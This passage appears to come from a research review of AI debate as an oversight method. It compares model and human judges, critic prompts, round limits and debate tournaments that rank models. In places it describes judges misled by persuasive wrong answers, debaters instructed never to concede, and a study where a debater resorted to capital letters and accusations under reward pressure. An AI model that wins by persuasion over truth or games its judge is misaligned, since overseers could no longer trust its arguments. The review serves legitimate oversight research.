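| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.3% | 22 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 3 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 93.6% | 24 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.6% | 104 | 28 |

The speeches had more influence on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B (last row of the table). They mostly led it to accept solutions it would otherwise have rejected, both correct and wrong, so its overall error rate hardly changed.

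A single critique also used fewer tokens. In the first pairing, the solution with one critique took about 31,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 38,000 for consultancy and about 60,000 for the full debate, not counting the tokens used to write the original solution. Testing a single critique can also reveal a benefit that comparing full debate with consultancy does not. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, adding the critic's opening to the bare solution significantly raised macro-F1, by 0.057, but the full debate did not significantly beat consultancy.

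Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to test time, when the judge labels finished answers. Rebuttals might still help if developers trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, for instance by giving them more varied arguments to learn from. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about their result for one and three rounds, noting that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds to attack their opponents' claims.

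The instructions may also have influenced the critic's opening statement, because the prompt in the code debates described a discussion of the solution over a series of rounds. A critic instructed to make only one statement might have written a different one, so a protocol designed for a single critique could do better or worse than these shortened debates.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps if it can recognise correct and wrong solutions better than the judge can from the solution alone, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two.

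In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by less than a point. Yet all the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that skill is not enough if the judge can check them just as well.

To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges in the three successful pairings checked in at least 78% of cases in every format. No person has verified Opus's labels, but a few mislabelled transcripts could not explain such a large drop for gpt-oss.

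In one gpt-oss debate, the judge ignored a useful objection. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic pointed out that the program failed on zero, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge then drew up a table of test cases in which the program handled zero correctly, citing a special rule that was not in the code. It accepted the program with 99% confidence.

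In one of the Opus debates, a weak objection helped the judge reject a proposer's grid with 165 wrong cells. In consultancy, the judge accepted the proposer's explanation that the output consisted of four copies of the input, some flipped, without testing it against an example that contradicted it. In the debate, the critic objected that the input should appear only once in the output, but later dropped the point. The judge still checked the objection against all five examples and rejected the answer.

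Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the results cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The pairings where debate helped also had the more capable models, and general ability could explain both the better critics and the more careful judges.

The first condition also depends partly on the prompts. When Qwen3.5-122B acted as the judge and saw only the solution, it scored 0.80 with the original prompt and 0.79 with the simpler one. As the critic, it scored about 0.86 on the same solutions. Because both roles used the same model, the gap probably comes from their different instructions. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of problems with known answers before using debate. That measurement would have to use the final prompts, because rewriting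 either the judge's or the critic's prompt could eliminate the advantage.

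## Experiments with human judges

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, capable model judges seldom changed a verdict after reading the rebuttals. Studies with human judges have produced conflicting results on whether debate helps people at all. The studies that found no benefit used the shortest debates, which may explain their results, but they also differed from the later studies in who debated, what the judges could read and what the researchers compared debate with.

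### One argument each, then one reply

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Freelance writers who had read a story argued for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, plus one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

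Judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. These scores cover about half of the questions, those where two ways of choosing the most tempting wrong answer agreed, but the pattern was similar on the rest. The quotations seem to have helped, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Too little reading time probably does not explain this, since accuracy hardly changed in a pilot when the limit varied between 60 and 120 seconds.

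The judges slightly favored longer arguments. Ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, although arguments for right answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues saw a similar preference in GPT-4-Turbo.

In this format neither writer responded to the other, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need rebuttals to work. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) by hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per answer and could look at the story. They answered after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition they saw quotations but no arguments.

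Judges could also abstain. Abstaining paid best for judges who were less than about 60% sure under the first pay scheme, and less than 75% sure under the second. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions.

| Material and incentive to abstain | First answer, right / wrong | Second answer, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, weak incentive | 74.8 / 17.1 | 74.8 / 17.5 |
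| Quotations and arguments, weak incentive | 72.8 / 20.4 | 72.2 / 20.7 |
| Quotations only, strong incentive | 63.3 / 13.7 | 66.7 / 13.7 |
| Quotations and arguments, strong incentive | 60.6 / 13.3 | 64.7 / 13.3 |

With the strong incentive, the share of right answers rose by 4.1 points after the rebuttals, but it also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw no arguments. Leaving out abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second turn or the pay scheme on accuracy. With 16 judges, they could have missed a small effect.

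The opening arguments also came from the single-turn study, whose writers had no reason to expect a reply. Writers who expect one may avoid claims that are easy to refute. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding rebuttals to finished arguments, which may differ from the effect of a debate planned for two turns.

### Debates that end when the judge is ready

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues let the judge, who could not read the story, decide how long each debate lasted. Two human debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each speech could have at most 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. A consultant had twice these limits. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or continued. The judge could also ask questions after each round.

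Continuing carried a small cost. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer at the end and t is the number of times the judge continued. For a judge who was 90% sure, another round was worth its cost if it would raise that to about 92%.

Judges were right after 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The amount of text differed less, at roughly 3,600 characters compared with 4,000, because debaters used more of their allowance in each round.

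The researchers chose the speech limits and the stopping rule based on pilots in which they took part. Debaters did not always use all the space that longer limits gave them, and shorter limits sometimes made it hard to present a coherent case. In another version, the judge stayed silent and the debate continued until both debaters agreed to end it. Those debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their argument was.

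Letting the judge decide when to stop did not fully solve this. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after switching answers. Together, these cases make up about eight of the 154 human debates. If one more round had corrected all of them, accuracy would have been about 89%. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

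However, they checked for early stopping only in the debates that judges got wrong. Judges may also have stopped after one round in many debates that they judged correctly. Without that number, we can't tell whether judges were less accurate in one-round debates than in longer ones. Even with it, a simple comparison by length would not show whether stopping early caused errors, because judges who choose when to stop tend to stop sooner on easy questions.

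In the same study, a flexible length was not enough for debate to help. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters under the same limits, judges scored 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy. Debates averaged 3.8 rounds and consultancies 4.2. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared. Michael and colleagues say they may not have optimised its prompt enough, so a better prompt might have made debate more useful.

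### What else changed between the studies

Michael and colleagues think the debates' open-ended length may have helped, because a debater who might always face another reply has more reason not to lie. They also list other differences from the earlier studies.

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Judge decides |
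| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers chosen for accuracy | The same group of 19 people who debated |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per answer | Quotations only |
| Questions to debaters | No | No | Yes |
| Incentive for judges | Bonus for each right answer | Bonus based on confidence, with some pay for abstaining | Hourly pay and a leaderboard |
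| Comparison | Story and quotations, no arguments | Story and quotations, no arguments | Consultancy |

The debates in the later study were not much longer than those in the two-turn study, averaging 2.7 rounds, including opening statements, rather than two. If length made a difference, it may have done so mainly through the debaters' expectations, since they never knew which speech would be their last.

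The difference in comparison conditions could matter at least as much. In the two-turn study, judges who saw no arguments could still read the story, and they got about 75% right with the weak incentive to abstain. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges began with almost no information, and in 91% of debates their first estimate was between 45% and 55%. That study compared debate with consultancy. Debate could beat that easy baseline and still add nothing for a judge who can read the story, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

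### Three rounds for everyone

Two later studies used debates of fixed length and still found that debate helped people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them. Consultancies also had three rounds, so they contained half as many speeches.

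Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose by 6.9 points after debate and fell by 7.5 after consultancy. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate, but about half of that difference came from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, which was not a significant difference.

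These results show that debate can help people even when they can't choose its length. They also show that debates between language models can help, although the GPT-4 debates that Michael and colleagues ran did not. But the studies used different debaters, sources and questions, so they don't show that the fixed length caused the improvement.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological claims for three rounds, writing at the same time. Each speech could have at most 100 words, to keep human judges' attention. The debaters knew from the prompt that there would be three rounds, so they could plan for the last one.

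The prompt also included the rule "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." Another instruction required each debater to argue from a broader position, even if it conflicted with facts the model had learned. Carro and colleagues added this requirement because models trained to be truthful might otherwise gradually come to argue the same position in different words. In one debate, the first debater defended the true statement that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The opposing debater had to argue as if no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, even after the first debater mentioned Concorde.

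These instructions keep the disagreement going until the last round, but they also rule out concessions, which might help the judge tell which side is wrong. All the debates used the same instructions, so the study cannot show whether the instructions affected the judges' accuracy.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the claim it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished about nine points higher, but the standard error of that final difference is nearly eight points. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than consultancy did.

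The consultant had the same 100-word limit as each debater, so people read at most 300 words from the consultant but up to 600 in a debate. People in the consultancy condition could also ask questions, while those in the debate condition read a finished transcript.

Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy further. In a separate condition, small groups of judges read the debate and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. The initial rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

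### People and models judging the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues tested each of the larger model judges in two ways. In one, the model simply judged the claim before and after the debate. In the other, they used the prompt to assign the model a belief about the general topic, which was correct half the time. They instructed the model to rely only on this belief and the debate, and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

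| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after | Assigned belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three of these changes are significant improvements: GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, although no model in the table gained as much as people, who improved by 16 points. Debate also lowered the accuracy of one small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5% when it had no assigned belief.

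The judge's prompt affected which models benefited. GPT-5.2 gained more without an assigned belief, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only with one. This is partly because models without an assigned belief already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve. An assigned belief brought their starting accuracy closer to that of the human judges, but it also gave them an instruction that people did not receive. Carro and colleagues note that telling a model both to hold a belief and to revise it may be contradictory. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from how the models followed the prompt.

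### Whether any study isolated length

None of these five studies assigned debate length at random. The single-turn study used only one length, Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues used three rounds throughout, and Michael and colleagues let each judge choose the length. The two-turn study comes closest to testing the effect of length, because the same judges answered before and after the rebuttals. But every judge saw the shorter debate first, and a judge who has already given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

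*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares round limits more directly, although it did not study human judges. The researchers trained separate debaters for one-turn and two-turn debates, so that each could adapt to its own limit, and judges were equally accurate with both. It is unknown whether human judges would also be equally accurate with both, or whether they would benefit from more than two turns.

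The human studies provide even less evidence about prompt wording. Carro and colleagues did not test debaters who were allowed to concede, and Michael and colleagues did not compare different prompts for GPT-4. The clearest result about instructions to human judges comes from the two-turn study, where encouraging people more strongly to abstain changed how often they answered but did not significantly affect their accuracy when they did.

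## Tournaments that rank models by debate

When researchers use debate to answer questions, they can check the results against an answer key. In a debate tournament, each model's score is the number of debates it wins, and no key shows how many it should have won. This makes it harder to notice when the protocol has distorted the ranking.

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, ran a tournament between eleven models on exam questions. They wanted a test that a model could not pass by memorising questions leaked into its training data.

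### From exam question to debate

Cao and Zhao drew 50 questions at random from MMLU-Pro and removed all the options except the official answer. In each debate, one model defends the official answer. Its prompt reads "Argue in favor of the correct answer." The other model, the challenger, is told in its prompt that the system has rejected this answer, and it has to propose and defend an alternative. The challenger chooses its own alternative because some of the original options would be obviously wrong.

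In each round the defender and the challenger speak once, and both can read the debate so far. GPT-4o judges the debate without being told which answer is official. It can reply "positive" if the defender made the stronger case, "negative" if the challenger did, or "continue" to ask for another round. Every debate has at least two rounds. If the judge has not chosen a winner after five rounds, the defender wins.

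Eleven models form 55 pairs. Each pair debated each of the 50 questions twice, swapping roles the second time, for a total of 5,500 debates. Each model took part in 1,000 debates, half of them as defender. The table shows each model's wins alongside its accuracy when it answered the same questions alone.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Rank | Debate wins | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 1 | 718 | 2 |
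| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 2 | 759 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 3 | 581 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 4 | 636 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 5 | 564 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 6 | 621 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 7 | 385 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 8 | 348 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 9 | 263 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 10 | 395 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 11 | 230 | 11 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of models and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, C, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, D. If there are no ties,

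τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Of the 55 pairs here, 48 keep their order and 7 change it, so τ = (48 − 7)/55, or about 0.75.

Three of the seven reversals come from Mixtral 8×7B overtaking GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Mixtral. Cao and Zhao attribute the rise of Claude 3.5 Haiku to better argumentation. They may be right, but Haiku had answered only one fewer of the 50 questions correctly than GPT-4o mini, one of the models it overtook.

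### Winning with a wrong answer

The defender wins when the judge prefers the official answer, and the challenger wins when the judge prefers another. A model can therefore raise its total both by defending right answers and by persuading the judge to reject them.

Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when defending the official answer. Cao and Zhao cite this as evidence that the method separates strong models from weak ones. But GPT-4o, the judge, chose DeepSeek's alternative in 45 of the 50 debates. Unless many of the official answers were wrong or DeepSeek's alternatives were equivalent to them, GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer in most of those 45. It was following its instructions, which were to decide which debater was more convincing and not to work out the answer.

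Cao and Zhao accept that judges may reward persuasiveness over correctness, but argue that empty rhetoric becomes less effective as questions get harder. They also note that counting only each model's debates as defender leaves the order of the top nine models unchanged. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a study of debate strategies, separates persuasiveness from correctness by reporting both a debater's win rate and the judge's accuracy when two copies of that debater argue. A tournament that reported both measures could show whether the top-ranked models also lead judges to correct answers.

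The challenger's task may also be harder for a model that knows the official answer is right. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. A weaker model that doesn't recognise the right answer would not have this disadvantage.

To test whether debate protects against leaked questions, Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test set. Its accuracy when answering alone rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original version. Against DeepSeek V3 it won 16%, compared with 17% before. Its win rate as challenger against DeepSeek fell from 12% to 6%, which they call a substantial drop, although it amounts to three debates out of 50. These differences are too small to show that memorising the answers made the model a worse debater, but they suggest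 that it helped little. This is partly because the rules give the defender the official answer anyway and require the challenger to argue against it.

### An upper limit that may hardly matter

Cao and Zhao report that the 5,500 debates contain "over 11,000" rounds. Every debate has at least two rounds, so 11,000 is the smallest possible total. If the total were 11,500, for example, there would be only 500 rounds above that minimum, so at most 500 debates (9%) could have gone past the second round and at most 166 (3%) could have reached the fifth.

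On that reading, GPT-4o nearly always picked a winner as soon as the rules allowed. Raising the upper limit from five rounds to ten, or lowering it to three, would have changed very little. The lower limit probably mattered more, because without it the judge might often have stopped after one round. Cao and Zhao chose a minimum of two rounds to reduce judge bias, but they do not compare it with a minimum of one.

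It is unclear, however, whether "over 11,000" is a count or just 5,500 multiplied by two, because the paper and its appendix do not break the debates down by length. The page for the logs, *DebateQA Benchmark Dataset*, describes "over 11,000 debate transcripts", which matches neither the number of debates nor, strictly, the number of rounds. The dataset was still empty in July 2026.

The upper limit on rounds could also matter with a different judge. If the judge answered "continue" every time, every debate would run to the fifth round and the defender would always win.

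### The same order with smaller gaps

Cao and Zhao repeated the tournament with seven different judges and four of the debaters. Each judge's tournament had 600 debates, with each model in 300 of them. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest number of wins.

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 | 116 |
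| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 | 147 |
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 | 172 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 | 121 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the test | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 | 2 |

Six of the seven judges put the models in the same order, which Cao and Zhao take as evidence that the ranking is robust. But the gaps between models varied widely by judge. With GPT-4o as judge, Mistral Large won more than three times as many debates as Mistral 7B. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, it won only about a third more. The debaters were the same models throughout, so the judge caused the smaller gap. Kendall's tau between these two judges' rankings is still 1, because tau ignores the size of the gaps.

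Mistral 7B's row is the most extreme because, as a judge, it consistently failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then recorded the default verdict, a win for the defender. Each model was the defender in 150 of its 300 debates, so a judge that always chose the defender would give every model exactly 150 wins, however well the model argued.

Partial failure would produce partial compression. Suppose a judge defaults to the defender in a share d of debates, regardless of who is debating, and otherwise behaves like GPT-4o. A model that won w debates with GPT-4o as judge would then be expected to win

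(1 − d) × w + d × 150.

With d = 0.73, the four models would win about 168, 161, 144 and 128 debates. Llama 3.1 8B awarded them 167, 162, 144 and 127 wins.

If Llama 3.1 8B failed to follow the format in 73% of debates, that would explain the close match, but so would guessing at random or always choosing the challenger in those debates, since all three give the same expected totals. A clearer prompt might fix a format failure, but a judge that can't follow the arguments would need to be replaced. Separate win counts for defenders and challengers would help distinguish these explanations.

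More rounds might help a weak judge too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained debaters on the verdicts of a model judge. When they weakened the judge, adding a third speech to the usual two brought accuracy nearly back to what the stronger judge had reached with two speeches. But the first debater resorted to bold type, capital letters and accusations in the third speech. Nobody has shown that a longer debate would widen the gaps in a tournament like this one.

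### What swapping roles can correct

Each pair of models in the tournament debated every question in both roles, so neither model could gain by defending the official answer more often. Moniri and colleagues also swapped sides on each of their open-ended topics, and they argue that this symmetry makes the evaluation fair no matter how weak the judge is.

Swapping roles stops a judge's preference for one side from favouring a particular model. But a judge that is fair in this sense can still provide no information, as happened with Mistral 7B. Moniri and colleagues' detailed results show a milder form of this problem with GPT-4 as judge. When Llama-2-7b debated a copy of itself, the same side won both debates on 24 of the 25 topics. The first speaker's side won both on 14 topics and the second speaker's side on 10, so GPT-4 was not simply favouring whoever spoke first. It seems to have found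 one position easier to support on most topics.

When Llama-2-7b then faced the larger Llama-2-13b, 19 of the 25 topics ended in a draw. In each draw, the same side won both debates, regardless of which model argued for it. A draw therefore means that any difference between the models was too small to overcome the advantage of having the better side, not that they argued equally well. A larger difference could overcome that advantage, as when GPT-4 beat Llama-2-7b on 24 topics.

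When two models swap sides for a second debate, they also swap places in the speaking order, so comparing the two debates cannot show whether the side or the order helped a model. Swapping also doesn't correct for judge preferences that favor the same model on both sides. If a judge favors long speeches, for example, a wordy model has an advantage in both debates.

GPT-4 and human judges may agree partly because of the debate topics. Moniri and colleagues asked three students to judge 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b, and the students agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them. If one position was easier to defend, the students and GPT-4 could both have favoured it without agreeing on which model argued better.

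### How strong the case for robustness is

The identical order under six judges is less impressive than it seems because the four debaters in that test were fairly easy to tell apart. In the main tournament, the closest two of the four, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini, were 72 wins apart. Seven of the ten gaps between neighbours in the full ranking were smaller. Even so, the judge trained on the test put Mistral Large only two wins ahead of GPT-4o mini in 300 debates each, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

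The same test gave some evidence against self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own writing. GPT-4o mini won 192 debates when it was the judge and 191 when GPT-4o was. Mixtral 8×7B won 127 when it was the judge and 126 when GPT-4o was. Mistral Large won slightly fewer debates when it was the judge than when GPT-4o was.

Cao and Zhao also looked for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found only one marginal violation of a consistent order across the 55 pairings. They propose using this consistency to place a new model efficiently, since a model that beats one reference model and loses to another should rank between them. Having few cycles suggests that the judge applies a consistent standard, but the standard may still be a poor one, since a judge that always chose the longer speech could also produce a ranking with no cycles.

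In a second tournament, five open models debated all 448 questions in the main GPQA set, with Llama 4 Scout as the judge. The ranking again had no cycles. Llama 4 Scout was also one of the debaters and won between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent. It may well have been the strongest of the five, but this time no other judge checked the result. Mixtral 8×7B had finished ahead of Llama 3.1 8B in the first tournament, by 395 wins to 348, but on GPQA Llama 3.1 8B finished slightly ahead and won 51% of the debates between them. That is close to a tie, and because the questions, the judge and most of the opponents were all different, the reversal can't be traced to any one of them.

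The choice of scoring formula seems to matter little. Cao and Zhao compared two ways of turning wins into ratings when some models have not debated each other. The Bradley–Terry model gives each debater a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each rating is. Adding one new model raised DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry score from 1963 to 1981. Cao and Zhao considered this change drastic and preferred TrueSkill for that reason, but every other score rose by 23 to 28 points, so most of the change was a uniform shift. The gap between the first and last of the original models shrank by 0.6% under Bradley–Terry and by 1.3% under TrueSkill. Both formulas kept the original eleven models in the same order as the simple win count.

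### What the tournaments held fixed

The two tournaments asked their debaters and judges to do rather different things.

| | Cao and Zhao | Moniri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 50 exam questions | 25 open-ended topics |
| Instructions to debaters | Defend the official answer, or reject it and propose another | Support a side "zealously", with convincing, factual and concise arguments |
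| Speeches per model | Two to five | Two |
| Who ends the debate | The judge, within the limits | Nobody, as the length is fixed |
| Instructions to the judge | Choose the more convincing arguments | Score both sides on seven criteria and choose a winner |
| If there is no clear winner | The defender wins | The topic is a draw |

If the debates of Cao and Zhao did average about two rounds, a typical debate in both tournaments had two speeches per model. None of the published prompts in either study includes the number of speeches each debater will have.

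Moniri and colleagues compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They report a normalised Kendall distance of 0.0833, meaning that the two rankings put 3 of the 36 pairs of nine models in opposite orders. This is equivalent to a tau of about 0.83. Both this tau and the tau of 0.75 between debate and exam accuracy measure agreement between debate and a different kind of test. A low tau could mean that debate measures something new or that it measures the same thing badly. Neither figure shows whether another debate protocol would produce the same ranking.

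Neither study tested that by changing the prompts or the round limits. Cao and Zhao varied the judge, the question set and the scoring formula, and Moniri and colleagues varied the judge. Changing the judge but not its prompt doesn't test whether the prompt's effect depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues changed both, the prompt affected debate's lead more with the smaller judge.

Cao and Zhao mention variation in prompts as one reason other interactive evaluations are hard to reproduce. They based their range of two to five rounds on earlier work, including that of Du and colleagues, which found little benefit from longer debates. But Du and colleagues measured whether agents in a round-table debate reached better answers. The number of rounds sufficient for that may be fewer or more than a judge needs to tell two good debaters apart. Cao and Zhao acknowledge that their fixed structure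 may miss some nuances of complex reasoning and suggest improving the format in future work.

### Newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks have changed other parts of the protocol. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the model judge with five human raters per debate. They entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The length was again fixed, at six turns.

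*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) warns that an adversarial debate does not automatically press a model hard enough to measure it accurately, and that the result depends on how carefully researchers design the interaction. In its benchmark, every model faces the same eight critics. In a round robin, no model debates itself, so the strongest model faces slightly easier opponents than the weakest does.

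*LivingArena* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of wording. Ten models take turns asking each other questions meant to expose gaps in knowledge, and three other models judge. Each of the 45 pairs plays eight matches of ten rounds, for a total of 3,600 rounds. The researchers also examine how much their conclusions depend on the strategic guidance the models receive and on the choice of subject areas. The models question each other instead of defending opposite sides, so guidance could have a different effect in a debate.

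## Which models and reasoning styles a shared protocol favours

In the tournaments, every model got the same prompts and length rules. The same treatment can still favour some models, because a protocol may require something that one model does easily and another does badly, such as giving explanations in a set form or arguing against its own answer. The score then measures that skill along with the ability the researcher cares about. To detect this, researchers have to report each model's score under more than one protocol. Many debate studies report only the group's accuracy, which can't show whether the gap between its members has changed.

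### Reasoning that the opponent never sees

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) paired two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether a student would have scored lower without coffee. One model, chosen at random, answered first and the other reviewed its answer. If they disagreed, each got one more turn, for at most four rounds including the first answer.

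Each model saw only the other's short written explanation and answer, not its private reasoning. The prompt told debaters to point out any flaws in the opponent's solution and refer to it explicitly, but DeepSeek often did neither. Of its 6,247 debate replies, 1,412 (22.6%) were 100 characters or shorter, and some were just "yes" or "no". Only 11 of Qwen's 5,986 replies were that short (0.2%, although the paper prints 0.4%). The two models' private reasoning was about equally long, and in the few cases the researchers read, DeepSeek had considered its opponent's argument.

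In those debates, Qwen received almost no argument from DeepSeek to evaluate. Vamosi and Forkert think this is one reason DeepSeek was less persuasive, even when it was right. But DeepSeek was also less accurate than Qwen before the debate (78.0% against 84.2%), so it had fewer correct answers to defend and more wrong ones to revise. The study did not include debates in which the opponent could read the private reasoning.

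*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that a reasoning model persuaded other agents more often when it showed them its thinking, by 21 percentage points on average. Some of those agents had started with the right answer, so the increase does not measure a gain in accuracy. The result shows that hiding a model's reasoning can reduce its influence on a debate.

Vamosi and Forkert also compared two prompts without any debate. With their own prompt, Qwen led DeepSeek 93.8% to 90.7% on the easiest category of question. With a prompt from earlier research, tested on 250 questions from that category, DeepSeek led 90.0% to 89.2%. Qwen's drop was statistically significant, while DeepSeek's score hardly changed. DeepSeek's lead with the earlier prompt is only two questions, which is too small to establish that the ranking reversed.

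A failure to follow formatting instructions can also look like a lack of knowledge. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. On 100 four-choice questions from MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. The software counted unreadable answers as wrong, so many of its answers were probably unreadable. Three copies scored 49% in a debate, and nine copies scored 45% in a vote. Some of that improvement may come from having more chances to produce a readable answer.

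### Roles that some models play badly

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debate formats across nine models. The cooperative format used Du and colleagues' procedure, with three agents and two rounds, counting the first answers as a round. In the adversarial format, two agents took opposite sides for three rounds, with one required to act as devil's advocate. The table shows average accuracy on seven text benchmarks, with about 500 questions from each.

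| Model | Alone | Cooperative debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.7% | 61.1% |
| Highest minus lowest | 15.2 | 14.8 | 25.4 |

(The paper prints 60.1% for GPT-4o-mini in the adversarial format, but its seven scores average 61.1%.)

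Cooperative debate left the spread between models almost unchanged, while adversarial debate widened it by about ten points and swapped the top two models. GPT-4o-mini led Qwen2.5-14B by 1.7 points in the cooperative format and trailed it by 2.5 in the adversarial one. This 4.2-point change is about two and a half standard errors if the answers are independent.

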